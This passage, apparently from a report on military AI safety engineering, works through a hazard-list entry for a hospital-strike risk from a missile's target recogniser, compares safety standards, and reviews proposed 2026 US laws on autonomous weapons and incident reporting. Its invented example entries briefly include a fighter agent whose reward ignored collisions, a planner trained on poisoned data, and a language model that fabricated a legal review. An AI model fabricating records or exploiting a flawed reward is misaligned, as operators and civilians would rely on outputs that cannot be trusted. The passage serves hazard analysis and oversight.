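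| Evidence | Recogniser wrong on 6 of 300 towers; map included 45 of 50 hospitals in a survey; monitor flagged 45 of 50 planted errors; crews rejected 40 of 50 flagged targets; 36 of 40 abort commands arrived in time |
| Remaining risk | Serious (catastrophic, Remote): about 7 in a million per firing |
| Who accepted the risk | Programme executive officer, 1 March, for 12 months |
| What reopens the entry | Retraining, a new threshold or camera, use outside the listed conditions, a hospital map more than 30 days old, any near miss, or an enemy's capture of a missile |

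The remaining risk follows from the evidence. If a hospital tower comes into view on 1% of firings and the map omits 10% of hospitals, an unmapped tower comes into view on 0.1%. The recogniser mislabels 2% of towers, and the monitor, crew and abort command together fail to stop about 35% of the resulting attacks:

0.001 × 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.000007 per firing

Without the map, the probability would be 70 in a million, ten times as high, but it would still be classed as Remote and the risk as Serious. An official who saw only the word "Serious" would have no reason to pay to keep the map current. If new construction left the map with only half the hospitals, the probability would rise to 35 in a million.

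The estimates are also uncertain. Six errors on 300 towers are compatible with a true error rate of about 0.7% to 4.3%, and that uncertainty alone means the remaining risk could be about 15 in a million. The entry excludes dusty conditions because all 300 towers were photographed in clear daylight. A force that wants to use the missile in a dusty region has to reopen the entry first.

### Short entries for other systems

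A programme can begin with shorter entries and fill in the rest later. The fourteen entries below illustrate causes explained earlier, and none comes from a real programme.

| Setting | Hazard | Main cause | First control | Reopen when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | A missile is diving at a grain lorry | Labellers marked long, covered lorries as launchers | Relabel the images using ground photographs | Someone adds newly labelled images |
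| Weapon | A missile is attacking a building that has a 30% chance of being civilian | The decision rule treats a wrong attack and a missed target as equally bad | Have targeting officers set the ratio | Rules of engagement change |
| Weapon | A missile is diving at an inflatable launcher beside a clinic | Enemy decoy | Exclude clinics from the search area | Troops find new decoys |
| Weapon | A missile with a replacement camera is heading for the wrong building | The new images are sharper than those in training | Approve each camera model separately | Staff fit a different camera |
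| Platform | An armed boat is about to fire on a fishing boat | A good average hid poor results on small wooden boats | Require an operator to confirm small boats | The boat moves to another coast |
| Platform | An uncrewed fighter is about to hit a crewed aircraft | The reward favoured close shots and ignored collisions | Add a filter that enforces a minimum distance | Engineers change the reward or filter |
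| Platform | A moving vehicle has returned control to an operator who misunderstands its mode | Long, quiet watches and little practice | Warn earlier and run regular drills | Handovers become rarer |
| Platform | A vehicle has stopped on a railway crossing | Its safe state is to stop at once | Clear the crossing before stopping | The route changes |
| Platform | A truck of explosives is waiting in a market | A timing function slowed it to match a second truck | Forbid waiting in crowded places | The timetable changes |
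| Decision aid | A commander is about to approve an attack on a clinic listed as a barracks | The record is old, and staff assume that the aid checked it | Show when someone last confirmed the building's use | The record passes an age limit |
| Decision aid | An aircraft is flying towards an enemy radar | The planner chose a route that its simulator overrated | Score the route in a second simulator | Analysts find a new radar |
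| Decision aid | A convoy is on a mined road that the planner rated safe | An enemy planted false reports in the training data | Compare the rating with recent patrol reports | A data supplier reports a break-in |
| Decision aid | A planner is recommending strikes too close to hospitals, and staff are approving them | It learned from plans that followed an older rule | Add a written check on distance | Commanders issue a new rule |
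| Decision aid | An officer is about to approve a target because of a legal review that never happened | A language model invented the review | Link each statement to a stored record | The programme replaces the language model |

Only the grain lorry's entry starts with a change to training data. The entries are invented, so the proportion is not evidence of anything. But if every control on a real list is "retrain the model", the analysts have probably not looked hard enough at the rest of the system.

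### How published formats compare

Under MIL-STD-882E, the *preliminary hazard list* that analysts draw up early needs only a brief description of each hazard and its causal factors. The tracking data that a programme keeps later covers much more, including the mishap, the system's mode, the software release, the control measures and how they were verified, the risk before and after those measures, and who accepted the risk.

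These tracking data cover most of the thirteen fields, but they have no separate fields for the training data, how someone would notice an error, the safe state or the events that reopen the entry. The software release is a poor substitute for a data version, because engineers can train two recognisers with the same code on different images. A programme can add the missing fields.

British researchers have put more effort into justifying the hazard list. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the safety consultancy Adelard, wrote templates for the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory that cover autonomous systems with learned components. Their hazard-analysis template is an argument for a team to complete rather than a form with columns. The team has to show that its members were suitably qualified, its method was appropriate, and it found all relevant scenarios and potential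 controls. American tracking data need not include this justification.

Another of their templates, for monitors, suggests how to fill in the field on noticing errors. It has separate guards for the environment, the system's health and the system's behaviour. For the missile, these could check for dust, a frozen camera image and a turn towards a point outside the search area. A team would still need its own fields for the details of each hazard.

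The York method AMLAS links a system hazard to a requirement that developers can test. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car 50 metres from a crossing, whose learned component must identify pedestrians in their correct position. For the developers, this becomes a requirement that the box the component draws around each pedestrian be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.

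The same step for the missile takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose the responsible authority will accept one hospital strike in a million firings. Using the entry's figures for the map and the other safeguards, the recogniser may mislabel no more than this share of towers:

0.000001 / (0.001 × 0.35) = 0.29%

The present recogniser mislabels 2%, about seven times the 0.29% target. By the earlier formula for failure-free tests, showing with 95% confidence that it meets the target would take about 1,050 different towers without an error. Improving the map might be cheaper. Hawkins and colleagues allow for such trade-offs, since safeguards without learned components can reduce the performance required of the learned component. They also want the allocation to reflect human weaknesses such as automation bias, so the 35% should come from exercises with real crews.

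AMLAS has two limits that matter for a hazard list. A team using it starts from the system's safety requirements and assumes they are correct. If nobody thought of hospitals when writing those requirements, the team could follow every step and still produce a sound argument for the wrong requirement. AMLAS also focuses mainly on components that engineers train on labelled examples before use, so it helps less with a dogfighting agent trained by reward.

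The UK Ministry of Defence's general safety standard, Defence Standard 00-056, treats a hazard log as a continually updated record of hazards, accidents and the sequences of events between them. This suits learned components, since a sequence can begin with a wrong label. But the standard covers all kinds of defence equipment, so a project has to add its own fields for data and model versions. The Ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, sets policy for governance and assurance throughout an AI system's life and leaves the layout of each hazard log entry to the project team.

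AOP-52, the NATO guidance that MIL-STD-882E cites, is useful for the hand-written software around a recogniser, such as the abort logic, but analysts should not expect it to cover training data or unfamiliar inputs. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI include traceability and reliability, which support keeping hazard records but do not specify what they should contain.

### Keeping the list up to date

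An entry can become wrong while nobody touches the weapon, so someone has to watch for the events that reopen it.

- *Retraining* cancels the evidence in every entry that depends on the old model. The hazard and the people at risk usually stay the same, so reviewers can concentrate on new test results and the rating.
- *A new theatre of war* changes the operating conditions and the people at risk. It may also remove a control, since a force may have no reliable map of hospitals there.
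- *A sensor change* calls for new tests even if the software is identical.
- *A near miss* calls for a fresh look at the causes and the probability, because the estimate may be far too low.

A single near miss can cast doubt on a hazard estimate, as the missile entry shows. The entry implies that an unmapped tower will come into view and be mislabelled by the recogniser on 2 in 100,000 firings (0.001 × 0.02), or 0.004 expected events in the first 200 firings. If a crew aborts an attack on a hospital during those 200 firings, either something very unlikely has happened or the estimate is wrong. The map may omit far more than 10% of hospitals, or the recogniser may be much worse in the field than in the test. The programme should stop relying on the rating until its staff have established which explanation is right.

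By the entry's figures, the other safeguards stop 65% of the attacks, so about two such near misses should occur for each hospital strike. A force that records only strikes would lose about two-thirds of the warnings. With better safeguards, near misses would make up an even larger share of the warnings.

An analyst who receives an incident report should first look for a matching entry. If the hazard and cause are both on the list, the analyst revises the probability. If the hazard is there but the cause is new, the analyst adds the cause and checks whether the existing controls work against it. If nothing matches, the analyst writes a new entry and asks why the original search missed the hazard, since it may have missed others for the same reason.

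This works only if the report contains enough detail. A report of "Missile aborted, operator unsure of target" could match a dozen entries. A useful report includes the image, the recogniser's output and confidence, the model version, the monitor's alarms and what the crew did. A missile destroys its own records when it explodes, so it has to transmit them beforehand.

### Proposed American laws in 2026

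Several bills before the US Congress in 2026 would have made some of this compulsory. Senator Adam Schiff introduced one of them, S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, on 8 June. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or attack targets. A weapon that searches an area for any launcher would count as autonomous, because under the bill a human who specifies only a general type of target has not selected a target.

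Its design requirements match many fields of the missile's entry. Each weapon would have to:

- keep records of its target data, its decision logic and its operators' actions, in enough detail for a later review;
- give operators feedback on the quality of its input data in real time or nearly so;
- stay within limits on time, area and targets, and stop if it cannot;
- if uncrewed, attack no new targets after losing communications unless a human had already selected them.

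A bill described in MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed to it. The bill would also protect people who report safety concerns and let them do so anonymously.

The bill has its own list of events that reopen a decision. An earlier approval would no longer cover a variant whose algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "materially differ". Countermeasures are a good addition to any hazard list, because an enemy's new decoy can make evidence obsolete even if the weapon stays the same. The list does not mention a new camera or new training data, though a reviewer might count retraining as a change of algorithm. Separate clauses on monitoring and testing would cover other changes to a weapon's design.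 The list also leaves "materially" undefined, and most semi-autonomous weapons would not need the review.

Three proposals included a central system for reporting incidents.

| Proposal | What people would report | Near misses | Planning software |
|---|---|---|---|
| House defence bill | Incidents and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's AI systems | Yes, if harm was foreseeable | Yes |
| Senate committee's defence bill | System failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Yes, by name | Probably |
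| S. 4697 | Operational incidents, weapon failures and unintended weapon behaviour | Not by name | Only as part of a weapon system |

The last column matters because of the Minab school strike, where investigators asked about targeting software at a headquarters. Under S. 4697, a similar case might go unreported if officials decided the software was not part of a weapon.

The description of the House programme comes from a subcommittee's draft, as summarised in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The draft defines an incident as an event in which an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside approved guardrails, or performs materially worse. Wiley considers the definitions very broad and expects that reporting could slow adoption, because contractors may hesitate to share unfinished models if every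 weakness is recorded.

Broad reporting helps hazard analysis because people at the scene rarely know which oddities will matter. But if staff receive 8,000 reports a week, they may start to disregard them, as the Washington Metro's dispatchers did with their alarms. A short form for minor events and a full investigation for near misses would probably work as a compromise.

A bigger weakness is the protection for people who report. The draft promises only that a person who reports in good faith will not face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". If a contractor's report led investigators to confirm a fault, the contractor could still lose work over that fault. Firms with the most to reveal would have good reason not to report.

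None of the proposals had become law by early December 2026. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its defence bill, including the reporting programme, on 22 July. A Senate vote to begin debate on its own bill failed on 14 July because of disputes over the conflict with Iran and the level of spending. The Senate Armed Services Committee had finished that bill's draft in June, and Arms Control Today reports that the draft's rules on autonomous weapons largely follow a different bill, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. S. 4697 therefore influenced the negotiations less than its detail might suggest.

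Staff from both chambers began reconciling the two defence bills in September, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). On 3 December the Senate majority leader took a first step towards a vote on a package that might include the result, but told reporters, "We're still negotiating". *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that the text might appear that weekend. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again.

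A law would also need staff to carry it out. S. 4697 would put the Pentagon's operational testing office in charge of the reporting system, and the Senate committee would have the same office check that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies. Arms Control Today notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Programmes can collect near misses for their own hazard lists now, without waiting for Congress.

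### Can a hazard list be complete?

A team can show that it searched well for hazards, but not that its list is complete, because no one can foresee everything an enemy or a crowded city will do. Critics may object that such a list gives false comfort. A careful search that finds no further hazards does not prove that none remain, but the team still learns more from it than from not looking.

Evidence of a thorough search includes the methods the team used, the time it spent, and the experience of its members. Two teams can also search independently and compare results. Suppose the first finds 30 hazards, the second finds 24, and 18 are the same. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the hazards, the total is

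24 / 0.6 = 40

Together the teams found 36 different hazards (30 + 24 − 18) out of an estimated 40 (30 × 24 ÷ 18), so about four remain. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The method assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find, which is seldom true. Both teams will tend to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, so the number remaining is probably higher than four. If the teams had only six hazards in common, the estimated total would be 120, a clear sign that the search was inadequate.

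Incident reports from service provide another check on the list. If 20 reports arrive in a year and three match no entry, the list missed 15% of the reported incidents. A programme should report this percentage to its reviewers every year. A rise would suggest that conditions have changed from those the analysts considered.

Bloomfield and colleagues offer a way to record the remaining doubt. They call a reason why a claim might not hold a *defeater*. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false. For the claim "we have found all relevant hazards", this could be a near miss that matches no entry in the hazard list. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as the fact that nobody on the team had ever worked in a desert. They also suggest building a counter-case, in which someone tries to refute the claim.

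A team can answer the desert defeater by inviting someone with desert experience. It can leave other defeaters open and show them to the official who accepts the risk. Showing them is more honest than claiming the hazard list is complete, and more useful than a general warning that surprises can happen.

Unlisted hazards are another reason to favour controls such as the abort command, which can work against a danger whatever its cause, as long as someone notices it. When two controls cost the same and reduce the listed risk equally, the better choice is the one that depends less on knowing the cause.

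### The pressure for speed

All this work takes time, which conflicts with the 30-day target for new commercial models in the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy memorandum.

The best reason for haste is that the enemy adapts. General Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, argued during the conflict with Iran that AI tools let leaders make better decisions "faster than the enemy can react". Early, small-scale use can also reveal hazards that analysts would not find in months of meetings.

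The reasons for taking time are strongest for weapons. The people in the hospital have no say in the schedule and cannot benefit from what the programme learns from their deaths. Fixing a shared fault later may also mean recalling every missile from every ship. A hurried team is likely to skip the slowest work, such as surveying hospitals or running exercises with real crews, although much of the missile's safety depends on it.

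A rough estimate suggests that the list itself is not the main source of delay. If a planner has 40 hazards and each entry takes 20 hours of staff time, the list takes 800 hours, or four weeks for a team of five. A team that started on the day a new model came out would use nearly all of the 30 days. But most of the fields do not depend on which language model the planner uses, so the team can write most of the list in advance. For example, an attack on a clinic listed as a barracks is the same hazard with any model.

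When a new model arrives, the team has to update only the version, evidence and rating in the entries that depend on it. If there are 15 such entries and each takes four hours, five people can finish in a day and a half. Testing will take longer, though a permanent test set and automatic scoring can shorten it. LawAI, a legal research organisation, notes that the defence act for fiscal 2026 calls for a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses, so each programme might not have to invent its own tests.

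Members of Congress seem to want the military to deploy AI quickly and keep records of incidents. The House bill includes both the incident programme and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The Senate committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems in the same draft that would restrict them.

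A team that has prepared may be able to finish the hazard list for a planner in 30 days. A missile's list should be finished before it is loaded on a ship, however long the survey and exercises take. If the memorandum's waiver board drops a required test, the evidence field should read "not tested, requirement waived", and the entry should name the official who accepted the risk without the test.
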